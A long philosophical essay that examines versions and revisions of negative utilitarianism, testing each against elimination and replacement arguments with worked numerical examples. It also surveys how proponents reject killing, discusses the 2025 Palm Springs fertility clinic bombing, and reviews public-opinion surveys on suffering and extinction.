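Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, distinguishes four negative theories by the weight they give to happiness. Let H be an outcome's total happiness, S its total suffering, and E the part of S that is extreme. In their simplest forms, the theories are:

1. Absolute negative utilitarianism: the outcome with the lower S is better.
2. Lexical negative utilitarianism: the outcome with the lower S is better, and if S is equal, the one with the higher H is better.
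3. Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism: the outcome with the lower E is better, and if E is equal, the one with the higher H − S is better.
4. Weak negative utilitarianism: the outcome with the higher H − kS is better, where k is some number above 1.

The word "lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where second letters matter only between words that start with the same letter.

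The nurse's theory is the absolute version. Ord imagines a joyful utopia, free of suffering, that is about to lose nearly all its joy and leave its inhabitants with Parfit's muzak and potatoes. Nobody would suffer from the change, so her theory gives her no reason to prevent it. Magnus Vinding replies that words such as "lose" make readers imagine disappointment, which the example rules out. He suggests choosing between the two worlds before either exists, and doubts that it would then be wrong to pick the less joyful one. This is a fairer test, but some readers will still pick the joyful world, and fear of loss can't explain their choice.

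If happiness breaks ties, the nurse may no longer kill everyone in a flawless paradise, because she should preserve their joy. But if one inhabitant is about to prick her thumb on a rose thorn, the lexical theory requires reducing everybody to muzak and potatoes if that would prevent the prick, even though the woman herself finds the scent of the rose well worth it. Nobody dies here, so a rule against killing wouldn't help. Vinding answers that the moment of pain has a victim, and that pleasure at other moments does not compensate that victim. This treats the moments of one woman's life like separate people, but few of us think a tired hiker wrongs herself by walking on to see the view.

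Weak negative utilitarianism lets enough happiness make up for any suffering. Whether it protects the world depends on k and on the facts. The table applies three values of k to the earlier replacement example, in which the present population's future held 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and the replacement population's held 200 and 90.

| Future | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
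| The present population | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| The replacement population | 110 | 20 | −70 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When k is 1, as in classical utilitarianism, the best option is to kill and replace everyone. When k is 2, replacing everyone is permissible, and when k is 3, the best option is to kill everyone and create nobody. Keeping the present population is the best option only if k is between 2 and 2.5. If the replacements suffered 80 units instead of 90, it would not be the best option at any value of k.

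Ord doubts that k means anything, because it requires a common unit for happiness and suffering. If the unit is moral importance, a unit of each matters equally by definition, so k has to be 1. If the unit is contribution to a person's well-being, the theory can imply that trades everyone wants are wrong. Suppose each person would accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. If k is 10, the trade scores 10 − (10 × 5) = −40 per person, so the theory implies that it is wrong even though it makes everyone's life better.

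Vinding suggests measuring felt intensity instead. Suffering of a given intensity might be worse for a person than equally intense happiness is good for her, in which case the trade would be bad for the people who make it. This answers Ord, but it moves k into the measurement of well-being. A classical utilitarian who measured well-being the same way would reach the same verdicts. Knutsson (2016), also replying to Ord, adds that classical utilitarians need a common unit just as much. He also doubts Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Exercise prevents illness, and a person who misses the first act is annoyed, so these people may be trading one suffering for another. That is plausible for the gym, but it doesn't apply to the stipulated trade, in which the happiness relieves no suffering.

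Ord suspects that many people drawn to these theories care most about whoever is worst off. To test this, he asks whether you would spare a very fortunate person a minor pain or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would help the wretched person isn't putting suffering first, and may be a prioritarian, who holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian wouldn't ruin a paradise to prevent a pinprick. But if she adds up everyone's weighted well-being, she could still justify replacing us with a large enough population of happy successors.

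### Where extreme suffering begins

The threshold theory looks like the most promising of the four, because it lets happiness outweigh a pinprick but not torture. Its difficulty is that pain comes in degrees. *Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with one person who has a headache of 100,000 units, as bad as brutal torture. Five people with headaches of 99,999 units seem worse, and 25 people at 99,998 worse still. Each step lowers the pain by one unit and multiplies the sufferers by five, so after 99,900 steps the headaches are only 100 units each and the number of sufferers has almost 70,000 digits.

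If every step makes things worse, the mild headaches together are worse than the torture. But under the theory, enough happiness can make up for a mild headache, and so presumably for any number of them. Happiness that made up for all the headaches would also make up for the torture, which is impossible under the theory.

A defender must therefore reject a step. With a sharp threshold at 10,000 units, one person suffering 10,000 units of pain is worse than any number of people suffering 9,999, although nobody could feel the difference.

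Ord claimed that on such a view a slightly worse pain must be "infinitely worse". In one of three replies, Knutsson points out that a defender need only say that it is worse than any number of the milder pains. Vinding similarly objects to Ord's assumption that real numbers can represent the badness of pain and be added up. These are fair complaints about Ord's wording, but they don't answer the argument about headaches, which relies only on the comparison at each step and the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

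Knutsson's second reply is that the threshold can be vague, like the line between bald and not bald. The forum post answers that if no step is the exception, then every step makes things worse and the conclusion follows. This argument is incomplete, because a defender can hold that some step is the exception without there being any fact about which one. But as with Parfit's chain of populations, each step is a bigger change than the loss of one hair. Each step here gives five times as many people a pain that is almost as bad, and it is hard to believe that any such step doesn't make things worse.

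Knutsson also suggests that the value of happiness may have a ceiling. If all the happiness in the universe can never be worth more than 1 million units and some torture counts for 2 million, happiness can outweigh suffering that counts for 500,000 units but never the torture. This revision doesn't require a sharp line between kinds of pain. But once the universe's happiness was worth 999,999 units, another billion blissful people would add at most one unit in total. Whether a happy child was worth having could then depend on how many happy people lived in another galaxy.

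One commenter on the post proposed giving up the threshold and accepting that bliss can outweigh torture, though only in astronomical amounts. This is the weak theory with an enormous k. It avoids the sequence of headaches, but the commenter admits that its adherents would in practice act much like threshold theorists. Both groups would prefer an empty world to any future with a realistic amount of torture.

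### An argument for the threshold

So far the threshold looks like a patch. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that people who have never been tempted by negative utilitarianism may be committed to one. He does not endorse the conclusion, but he derives it from five principles that many people find plausible:

1. Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
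2. Transitivity, as in the discussion of Arrhenius's theorem: being at least as good carries over along a chain of comparisons.
3. Separability: adding the same unaffected people to two populations doesn't change which is better.
4. Some number of lives spent in agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
5. Whatever good lives we add to the world, adding enough lives not worth living alongside them makes the whole addition a change for the worse. This holds even if those lives are only just not worth living.

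Call a life that is almost worth living "mildly bad". The argument has three steps.

1. One life of agony is worse than any number of mildly bad lives. Suppose instead that it were at least as good as a million of them. By separability and transitivity, we could repeat the exchange for each of ten billion lives of agony. Together they would be at least as good as ten million billion mildly bad lives, which the fourth principle rules out.
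2. Take any number of blissful lives. By the fifth principle, there is some number of mildly bad lives, n, such that adding both groups makes the world worse.
3. One life of agony is worse than those n lives, so putting it in their place makes the addition worse still.

It follows that adding one life of agony makes the world worse, however many blissful lives come with it.

Mogensen examines the drawbacks of denying each principle. He can't take giving up transitivity seriously. Without separability, the value of having a child could depend on people in places and times we can't affect. Giving up completeness is more plausible, since two populations may not be equally good even when neither is better. But the other principles still imply that some number of lives of agony outweighs any amount of bliss. If that number is ten billion, giving up completeness may not help much. Mogensen cites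 an estimate of 10²⁸ for the expected number of future people, and ten billion is one in a billion billion of those.

Anyone who denies the fourth principle will probably accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as classical utilitarians already do. This is the claim that a large enough number of mildly bad lives is worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony.

Someone could deny the fifth by holding that some lives are good enough to justify any number of mildly bad ones. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life a pair of scores, (a, b), where a measures deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, and b measures trivial pleasures and pains. We add up each score separately and compare the a totals first. One life at (1, 0) and a million at (0, −1) add up to (1, −1,000,000), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0). There are roughly 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions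 of bristlemouth fish in the actual world, and if most animals' short lives are slightly worse than nothing, the best human lives could still outweigh them all. Many people will find that as hard to accept as the threshold.

The threshold does little to block the elimination argument. Somebody in the future will almost certainly live a life of agony, so on this view it would be better if nobody else were ever born. Mogensen notes that a defender could place the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. The defender could also point out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what anyone ought to do.

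Mogensen also doubts that intuition directly supports the threshold. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, and a few citizens leave when they find out. Readers who sympathise with them may conclude that no amount of happiness could make up for the child's suffering. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to what the city does to her. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country, and that the city isn't using her but would have to be destroyed in the course of rescuing her, he no longer feels that her suffering outweighs the city's happiness. If he is right, the story supports a rule about how to treat people but provides little evidence about how much suffering counts.

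Lexical theories also have trouble with risk. If avoiding extreme suffering always comes first, the nurse shouldn't drive to her daughter's wedding, because there is a tiny chance that someone will burn in a crash. She could justify the drive only if staying home carried a greater risk of extreme suffering.

### Gustafsson's counterexamples

Gustafsson (2022), in a draft paper also called *Against negative utilitarianism*, concedes that many objections to the theory apply equally to classical utilitarianism, and he wanted one that doesn't. In his "Bliss versus Torture" case, described earlier, the theory implies that enough pinpricks at the end of blissful lives outweigh one person's century of torture. The threshold theory avoids this result because it holds that no number of pinpricks adds up to torture.

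Gustafsson applies the threshold theory to a different case. In one outcome, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss, and one person then feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone spends a century in pain that falls just short of severe. Under the theory, the century of pain is the better outcome, however many people endure it.

In his *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* (2022), Vinding argues that if the line falls between mild discomfort and genuine pain, the second outcome is only a century of mild discomfort, and choosing it is less shocking. But with the line that low, one brief, genuine pain outweighs any amount of bliss, which is close to the rose thorn case. If the line is higher, the almost-severe pain in the second outcome is terrible. Vinding also answers that the line need not be sharp, but this runs into the problem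 already raised by the headache example.

He also argues that classical utilitarians face such cases. Suppose a century of torture counts for −1 million units, and a tiny pleasure for 0.001. In one outcome, everyone lives a century that feels neither good nor bad. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure, and then one tiny pleasure. The fifty-year periods cancel out, so with slightly more than a billion people the tiny pleasures outweigh the one uncompensated century. A classical utilitarian must therefore choose the second outcome, in which everyone is tortured for at least fifty years. Gustafsson answers a milder case of this kind by saying that readers imagine the tiny pleasures as too faint, since by definition they are strong enough to cancel equally tiny pains. Vinding says that this assumes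 what is in dispute. He is right that classical utilitarianism has a comparable problem, but that doesn't make the threshold theory's choice of a century of pain any easier to accept.

### Needs and preferences

The revisions so far are all based on how people feel. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("Different Versions of Negative Utilitarianism"), found none of the versions based on pleasure and pain satisfactory, but thought two versions based on preferences deserved further study. A painless death frustrates people's plans and wishes, so a theory that counts preferences gives a reason to object to the nurse's device.

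Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, recognises two needs, not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed", and treats them as independent and equally important. His theory does not settle cases in which helping some would frustrate the needs of others. He leaves those cases to a wider ethical inquiry, and calls this deferral a side constraint on minimising.

Häyry tests his theory with a Big Red Button that would make humanity vanish. Under a theory that counts only suffering, someone would have a duty to press it. Under Häyry's theory, humanity accepts its own suffering by choosing to continue, so nobody has that duty. Humans would be entitled to die out if they all agreed to, and he thinks this would be rational.

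This treats humanity as one agent that decides for itself. When Häyry discusses having children, however, he counts the future child separately from the parents who would bring it into an existence with pain and frustration. That gives him a strong presumption against having children. If future people count separately there, they should also count separately when someone decides whether to press the button. Pressing it would then frustrate the living but spare everyone who would have come later. Häyry's theory defers conflicts of this kind to further inquiry, so it does not rule out pressing the button. It also does not settle which of two patients in pain should get a nurse's only dose of morphine.

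Roger Chao's *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism* (2012) proposes minimising the average amount of frustrated preference per person. Suppose each of 8 billion people will have 20 units of frustration if left alone and 50 if killed, and each later generation will be the same size, with 20 units per person. If everyone is killed now, the total is 400 billion units. If they live, the total reaches 480 billion after two more generations, so minimising the total favours killing them. The average is 50 if they are killed and 20 if they live, so Chao's theory favours letting them live.

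The protection depends on later people being no worse off. If they would have 60 units of frustration each, four more generations would raise the average to 52, and killing everyone now would be better. Averaging also brings back the replacement argument. A trillion creatures who wanted only what they already had would have no frustration, so killing all 8 billion humans and creating those creatures in their place would lower the average to about 0.4. Chao would prefer to have both populations, but if there weren't room for both, the creatures would have to replace us.

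Chao's theory permits having a child only if that doesn't raise the average, though the parents' own wish for one counts too. He accepts that someone in the worst misery may have to go on suffering if the resources that could help them would lower the average more elsewhere. He compares this to triage, but a doctor doing triage may pass over the worst case because she can't help him much. Chao's formula could require leaving a man in agony to spare many others a minor disappointment.

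### Forbidding killing

The other way to revise the theory is to keep its value and change what it requires people to do. A ban on killing does this, whereas Hare's advice about good dispositions leaves the same acts right. Philosophers call such a ban a side constraint, meaning a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however much the goal would gain. The ban rules out killing by R. N. Smart's ruler and by a classical utilitarian who wants to replace us. Vinding points out that many philosophers who give priority to reducing suffering also hold values that would prohibit destroying the world.

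A negative utilitarian who accepts a ban on killing would still have to welcome an agreement by everyone to stop having children. The ban would also allow her to put something in the water supply that painlessly made everyone infertile. If an asteroid were about to destroy all life instantly, she could let it come without killing anyone. Deflecting it would be wrong by her theory, since people and animals would go on suffering.

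She could add a rule against sterilising people without their consent and a duty to save lives. The duty is the bigger change, because the rule only limits how she reduces suffering, while the duty would make her act against that aim by preserving a world that her value ranks below an empty one.

Constraints can also have unwelcome results in smaller cases. An absolute ban on killing forbids killing one person to save a million from torture, and many people would make an exception when so much is at stake. But the nurse's device would prevent all future suffering, and no stakes could be higher. If the ban allows exceptions when the stakes are high enough, she may have to use the device after all.

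### Settling for good enough

Satisficing is the view that an act is right if its results are good enough, even when another act would have better ones. Suppose the future will contain 100 units of suffering if nobody acts, and that 20 or less would be good enough. A programme of medicine and farm reform would reduce the suffering to 15, and the device would reduce it to 0. A satisficer may choose the programme, even though a maximiser would have to use the device.

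But she may also choose the device, because zero suffering is certainly good enough. Satisficing removes the duty to kill everyone but still permits it. If the programme could only reduce suffering to 30, only the device would meet the standard, and the duty to use it would return. The rule also permits leaving people in pain for no reason. If she could lower suffering from 15 to 10 without burdening anyone, she would do nothing wrong by choosing not to.

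### More than one principle

Popper's list included tolerance and the fight against tyranny as well as the urgency of suffering. The fight against tyranny was meant to protect the other two, so the case against the ruler depends mainly on tolerance. A ruler who ends everyone's life without asking plainly doesn't respect their moral decisions. But tolerance can't always take priority. If a burned child's parents refuse morphine for her on religious grounds, most nurses would want to overrule them. As Shearmur complained, Popper left such conflicts unresolved, so anyone who adopts his list needs judgement to apply it.

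Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, gives a practical reason to prefer such a mixture. Karnofsky, who has helped to fund effective altruist organisations, argues that anyone who maximises one thing is likely to damage other things, which may matter in ways they haven't noticed. He concludes that maximising is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have picked the right thing. Effective altruists can't define or measure the good they want to maximise, and they disagree about what it is. Some think a future with more people in it is better, others think it is worse, and the two groups would be enemies if they followed their views without reservation.

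Karnofsky considers the reply that a sensible maximiser would be honest and cooperative anyway, because that usually works best. He thinks this is probably true but doubts it would persuade everyone. If even a fifth of a movement's utilitarians concluded that their theory allowed lying, the movement would be noticeably dishonest. He credits its members' good behaviour to their moderation and mixed values, and recommends more of both. One commenter on the essay thought people are already under more pressure to be moderate than to be radical, since they want to be liked and to live normal lives.

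Karnofsky's warning is good advice for anyone unsure of their value, but it gives no reason for restraint to someone certain that only suffering matters, which is the person the elimination argument is about. Karnofsky also thinks honesty is good in itself as well as useful. This second principle gives even someone with no doubts about the first a reason for restraint.

### Giving weight to rival theories

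A negative utilitarian who is less than certain could weight each theory's verdict by how likely she thinks it is to be true. In the previous section's table, painlessly emptying the world scored +400 for a negative utilitarian and −600 for a classical one. If the nurse is 70% confident in the negative theory and 30% in the classical one, the act scores

0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 600 = 100

so she should still do it. She should refuse only if her confidence in the classical theory is above 40%.

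If p is her confidence in classical utilitarianism, the weighted value of an outcome is p(H − S) + (1 − p)(−S), or pH − S. That ranks outcomes exactly as weak negative utilitarianism does with k = 1/p. Being torn between these two theories is therefore no safer than holding the weak theory, because people escape both elimination and replacement only in the same narrow range.

To do better, she has to give some weight to a theory that condemns killing in itself. Suppose she is 65% confident in the negative theory, 30% in the classical one and 5% in a theory on which killing everyone is a terrible wrong. If that wrong counts for −1,000 units, the device still scores +30. If it counts for −10,000, the device scores −420 and she should refuse. But the three theories don't specify how a violation of rights compares with a unit of pain, so she would have to choose the number herself, and her choice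 would determine whether she should use the device.

### Compromise

Someone who holds a value could bargain with people who have different ones, without doubting her own. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this moral trade in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians filled the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get almost everything it wanted.

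Trade works best when the same resources can nearly satisfy both sides. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings with a great deal of both. Trade works badly between two groups that each want as much as possible of their own precise ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such groups to worshippers of different gods, who have little to offer each other because they agree that worship matters most.

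A negative utilitarian should be easy to compromise with. She doesn't need galaxies of her own, and others could meet most of her demands by keeping torture out of theirs. She would still prefer an empty universe, but she might accept a nearly painless one as the best she could get.

She is also the easiest person to threaten. Someone who cares little about suffering could threaten to cause a great deal of it unless she gave in. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy most of the future's value on views that give extra weight to bad things. Compromise restrains only people who need others' cooperation, as the case of Shulman's dictator showed.

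### The price of each revision

Arrhenius's theorem already suggested that no ranking of populations would be free of unwelcome results, and changing the rules for action has costs too.

| Revision | Outcome it removes | Outcome that remains | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness breaks ties | Killing everyone in a flawless paradise | Killing everyone in a paradise with one pinprick | Happiness counts but almost never affects a choice |
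| Only extreme suffering takes priority | Ending a paradise over a pinprick | Emptying any world in which someone will suffer extremely | Tiny differences in pain, and tiny risks, can decide everything |
| Suffering counts k times as much | Giving up vast happiness to prevent a pinprick | Elimination if k is high, replacement if it is low | Condemns trades that everyone wants, or becomes classical utilitarianism |
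| Häyry's two needs | A duty to press the button | Voluntary extinction, and a strong presumption against having children | No verdict when needs conflict |
| Chao's average | Killing everyone to spare equally frustrated later generations | Killing everyone if later people would be much worse off, or if more contented beings need the room | May pass over the person who suffers most |
| A ban on killing | The ruler's weapon, and replacement by killing | Voluntary extinction, secret sterilisation, letting the asteroid come | Forbids killing one person to save a million from torture |
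| Settling for good enough | A duty to empty the world when something else would do | Permission to empty it | Permits suffering that someone could prevent at no cost |
| Several principles | Killing everyone without their consent, if tolerance comes first | Killing everyone, if suffering comes first | No rule for conflicts between principles |
| Weight for rival theories | Emptying the world, for someone with enough doubt | Emptying the world, for someone confident | Needs a common scale that nobody knows how to set |
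| Compromise | Emptying the world, for someone who needs cooperation | Emptying the world, for someone who doesn't | Exposure to threats |

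## Do the people who hold these values reject the outcomes?

The revisions in the last section matter most to people who hold these values but want to avoid an emptied or repopulated world. Some writers who give priority to reducing suffering think an empty world would be better than ours, but hardly any think it would be right to kill everyone to bring it about.

### Writers who give priority to suffering

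Describing his own moral view in 2023, Knutsson wrote that "an empty world is the best possible world" and that every realistic future is appalling. He would not call the empty world good, because he distrusts the categories of good and bad and prefers to say only that one thing is better or worse than another. But he does not conclude that anyone should bring it about. He thinks people should be honest and considerate and should not manipulate others, and that these requirements are as basic to morality as anything is. He also counts humiliation, ruined projects and acts of harming others as bad in themselves, so he does not hold a single-value theory, even though he ranks the empty world first, as the nurse's theory does.

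Knutsson considers it an advantage of his view that it never recommends a clearly immoral act. He says this is partly because it "lacks a central overarching principle that can have implications", and that he did not design it to escape the elimination argument. The drawback is that nobody can work out from his view what the nurse should do. He denies that reducing suffering always comes first, but he leaves open whether preventing something like the lifelong torture of a million beings might matter more than keeping any promise, and the nurse's device would prevent far more than that.

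Vinding emphasises cooperation and character. His book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) has a chapter called "We Should Be Cooperative". In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he suggests that, other things being equal, it may be morally better to have an excellent character than serious vices. The introduction he wrote with Knutsson for the Center for Reducing Suffering also describes views that balance reducing suffering against respecting autonomy. Someone who respects autonomy for its own sake has a reason to refuse the device even if she needs nobody's help.

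Häyry says he tested his theory against his own intuitions about murder, extinction, abortion and other cases, and adjusted it as he went. He rejects killing all sentient life, partly because animals usually try to survive. He isn't sure what follows from that, but thinks it safer to treat their instinct as a possible will to live. Because he adjusted the theory to fit his intuitions, his rejection is good evidence of what he believes, but weaker evidence that someone who started with the theory would also reject killing all sentient life.

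Pearce comes closest to accepting the outcome in principle while opposing it in practice. In his essay on the pinprick, his reasons for leaving the world alone are all practical, but elsewhere his opposition seems less conditional. When he called destructive uploading "a holocaust option", he sounded as if he would still refuse even if nobody could be distressed.

Many people who would welcome human extinction also reject killing as a way to bring it about. Eulogies for Everyone's *The World* (2026), an essay on the varieties of this view, reports Émile Torres's finding that most of them accept extinction only through people choosing to stop having children. A very small number, mostly environmental extremists, have advocated killing everyone. Torres has some sympathy with the idea that extinction would be better, but also accepts only the voluntary route.

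### Classical utilitarians

J. J. C. Smart accepted implications of utilitarianism that he disliked. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he discussed a sheriff whose only way to prevent a riot that would kill hundreds of people is to frame an innocent man and have him executed. "Even in my most utilitarian moods I am not happy about this consequence," he wrote, but he insisted that a utilitarian must admit that she might be in circumstances where she ought to be unjust. He also acknowledged that a pure hedonist should prefer contented sheep to humans. He was less reluctant about population size, and said he couldn't help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings.

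Peter Singer rejected the empty world in "Should This Be the Last Generation?", a 2010 newspaper essay about Benatar's book. He asked readers to imagine that everyone agreed to be sterilised, so nobody now alive would lose anything. He thought it would still be wrong to choose a universe without sentient life, because "for most people, life is worth living". His judgement also rested on his expectation that people would greatly reduce suffering over the next century or two. A classical utilitarian who shares his optimism should agree, so his theory and his verdict do not conflict here.

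Replacement is a harder test for Singer. His earlier denial that persons are replaceable depended on giving weight to a person's preference to go on living. Since his 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he has defended hedonistic utilitarianism, which gives such preferences no weight of their own. He therefore has no obvious objection to Suboptimal Earth.

Other classical utilitarians accept the outcomes outright. Bentham's Bulldog accepts replacement. Tännsjö would welcome robot successors and also accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. In his 2023 essay, Knutsson complains about a habit that makes such acceptance easier. People tell themselves that every moral theory has counterintuitive implications, and then come to regard a monstrous act as permissible because their favourite theory permits it. He answers that if every existing theory is that bad, nobody has to choose one.

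### Who is left to ask

These writers are few, and they are not a random sample of people who have found the theories attractive. Someone who is attracted to negative utilitarianism but can't accept its implications will probably give it up or restrict it, as Hedenius did when he exempted life as a whole from the duty to abolish bad things. Those who still call themselves negative utilitarians are likely to be the people who are least troubled by the implications or have found a way to avoid them.

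Philosophers who hold these values also have reputations to protect. One who said she would use the nurse's device would alarm her colleagues and students. A negative utilitarian has an extra reason to sound reassuring, since frightening people or discrediting the cause would be wrong under her own theory. We should therefore expect her to refuse in public whether or not she would use the device in private. A refusal is better evidence when it commits the writer to something the theory wouldn't require. Knutsson makes such a commitment when he claims that honesty matters apart from its results, because others can then criticise him if he deceives them to reduce suffering.

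Writers can also gain by sounding extreme. Someone with a small online following may attract more attention by calling for life to end than by explaining why nobody should hasten that end.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The bomb injured four people, and investigators believed the bomber was the only person killed (Hernandez, 2025, *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*). An FBI spokesperson said investigators thought his motive was anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children (The Washington Times, 2025).

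ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that in his writings he cited negative utilitarianism and "pro-mortalism", the idea that sentient beings should die as soon as possible to prevent future suffering. He also identified with "efilism", from "life" spelled backwards, whose followers think that all sentient life should end. Pozzoli (2025) notes in *Murder of the Universe?* that nobody had previously linked efilism to ideological violence.

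He appears to have accepted the conclusion that most of the philosophers reject. But his attack was not an example of a value taken to its limit. It injured strangers, frightened many more people and did nothing to end suffering, so a negative utilitarian should condemn it too. His beliefs also explain only part of what he did. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) reports that he described himself as having a personality disorder, and he was grieving for a close friend who had recently died by suicide. Brian Levin, founder of the Center for the Study of Hate and Extremism, said that the anti-natalist movement "specifically condemns violence" and that the bomber had embraced a distorted version of its ideas.

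Benatar, whose book the press connected with the attack, replied in The Philosophical Salon that he is not a utilitarian and does not favour death. He thinks death seriously harms the person who dies, which is one reason not to create people who will die. He also thinks killing violates people's right to decide when continuing to live would be worse than dying. He pointed out that his book had defended a legal right to have children, even though he thinks having them is wrong. He made that defence in 2006, so it was not a response to the attack.

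A moderator of r/antinatalism and two related forums quickly condemned the Palm Springs attack. Gizmodo's *Reddit Bans Fringe Anti-Humanity Group After Attack on Palm Springs IVF Clinic* quotes the moderator, who called it "unjustifiable, incoherent, immoral, and disgusting" and said that people should make their own reproductive decisions. The moderator also hoped the clinic would rebuild and resume its work. Someone who cared only about preventing births would have no reason to hope for that, so the statement suggests the moderator also values people's freedom to decide. The moderator may equally have been trying to save the forums, since Reddit was removing anything that encouraged violence.

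Inmendham, the YouTuber who reportedly coined the word "efilism", called the bombing "stupid, dumb, pointless", criticizing its effectiveness as much as its morality. Reddit banned r/Efilism, which had about 12,000 members. Gizmodo says the forum advocated violence, while Pozzoli says it had rules against violent speech, though perhaps partly to satisfy Reddit. Pozzoli also reports that several prominent efilists had justified violence, played it down or called for it directly. So not everyone in these circles rejects killing, but the published anti-natalist philosophers do, and so did the moderator of the main anti-natalist forum.

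### Surveys about the experience machine

Surveys cover far more people than the published record, but few of their respondents hold a single-value theory. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 13% accepted or leaned towards entering Nozick's experience machine and 77% accepted or leaned towards staying out. Only a small minority were hedonists about well-being, so the result mostly shows that people who reject hedonism also reject the machine.

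In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could now leave it. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed. When he told them that in reality they were rich artists in Monaco, 50% stayed.

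Many of De Brigard's students seem to have preferred the simulated life they already had, even to a real one in Monaco. Most should have chosen Monaco if people refuse Nozick's machine purely because they value contact with reality, and more should have chosen it if people care only about how pleasant their experiences are. This result weakens the machine as evidence against hedonism, but it doesn't show that people would be willing to enter one.

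### How the public weighs suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people, recruited online and mostly in the United States. In one, 474 participants considered a world where everyone's experiences were either like falling in love or like being tortured. Some participants imagined different people having each kind of experience, and others imagined each person having both. The researchers asked what proportion of happiness would make the world's existence better than its non-existence. The average answer was about 75% in both versions, which in the first means roughly three happy people for each one in torment.

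The pain of torture may be more intense than the pleasure of love. In a later experiment with 278 participants, the researchers therefore described mild feelings and specified that the good and bad ones were equally intense. The average answer fell to 62% for a population, and the most common answer was 51%. More than a third of participants gave suffering little or no extra weight.

These averages correspond to particular forms of weak negative utilitarianism. If happiness and suffering balance in a world where 62% of people are happy and 38% are just as intensely unhappy, suffering counts about 1.6 times as much as happiness. With that weight, the present population in the last section's replacement example scores about 35 and the replacement population about 54, so replacing everyone produces the best outcome. If the participants who needed 75% had been comparing equal intensities, their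 weight would be 3, and an empty world would come out best.

It doesn't follow that they would approve of killing anyone. Caviola and colleagues point out that people often think it wrong to bring about an outcome that they rank higher. They describe an earlier pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which 14 people could press an imaginary button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and all but one said that no number of people feeling pleasure would change their mind. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites another survey by Caviola's group, in which people wanted an average of about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. The center favours giving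 priority to suffering, so this result suits its case, but the gap between 3 and 100 at least suggests that the answer depends heavily on whether people are judging a world or creating it.

Other experiments in the 2022 paper count against the procreation asymmetry. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), 157 participants gave an average rating of 5.06 to adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million people with neutral lives, and 3.08 to adding an extremely unhappy person. These ratings are almost equally far from the midpoint of 4, so participants thought creating a happy person was about as good as creating an unhappy one was bad. A person who values only the absence of suffering would have rated adding the happy person a 4.

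Participants also accepted in specific cases what they rejected in the abstract. They tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first 1,000, because the extra people raised the average. But when the researchers asked directly whether adding unhappy people in this way was good, participants said it was bad. They also leaned less towards the average when told to think carefully, so a quick answer to such a question is not a considered judgement. Reinstein summed up two expert evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, a review service, and described it as a strong start that needs further work before anyone can be confident about what people in general believe.

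### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and about 78% said yes. The researchers then gave larger British and American samples three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these from best to worst in that order then said whether the difference was bigger between the first two or the last two. Those who chose the last two considered extinction uniquely bad, since the loss of the final 20% mattered more to them than the deaths of the first 80%.

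| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors eventually build a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The figures show the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. That share differed clearly between killing and sterilisation in Britain, but in the American sample the difference was too small to rule out chance.

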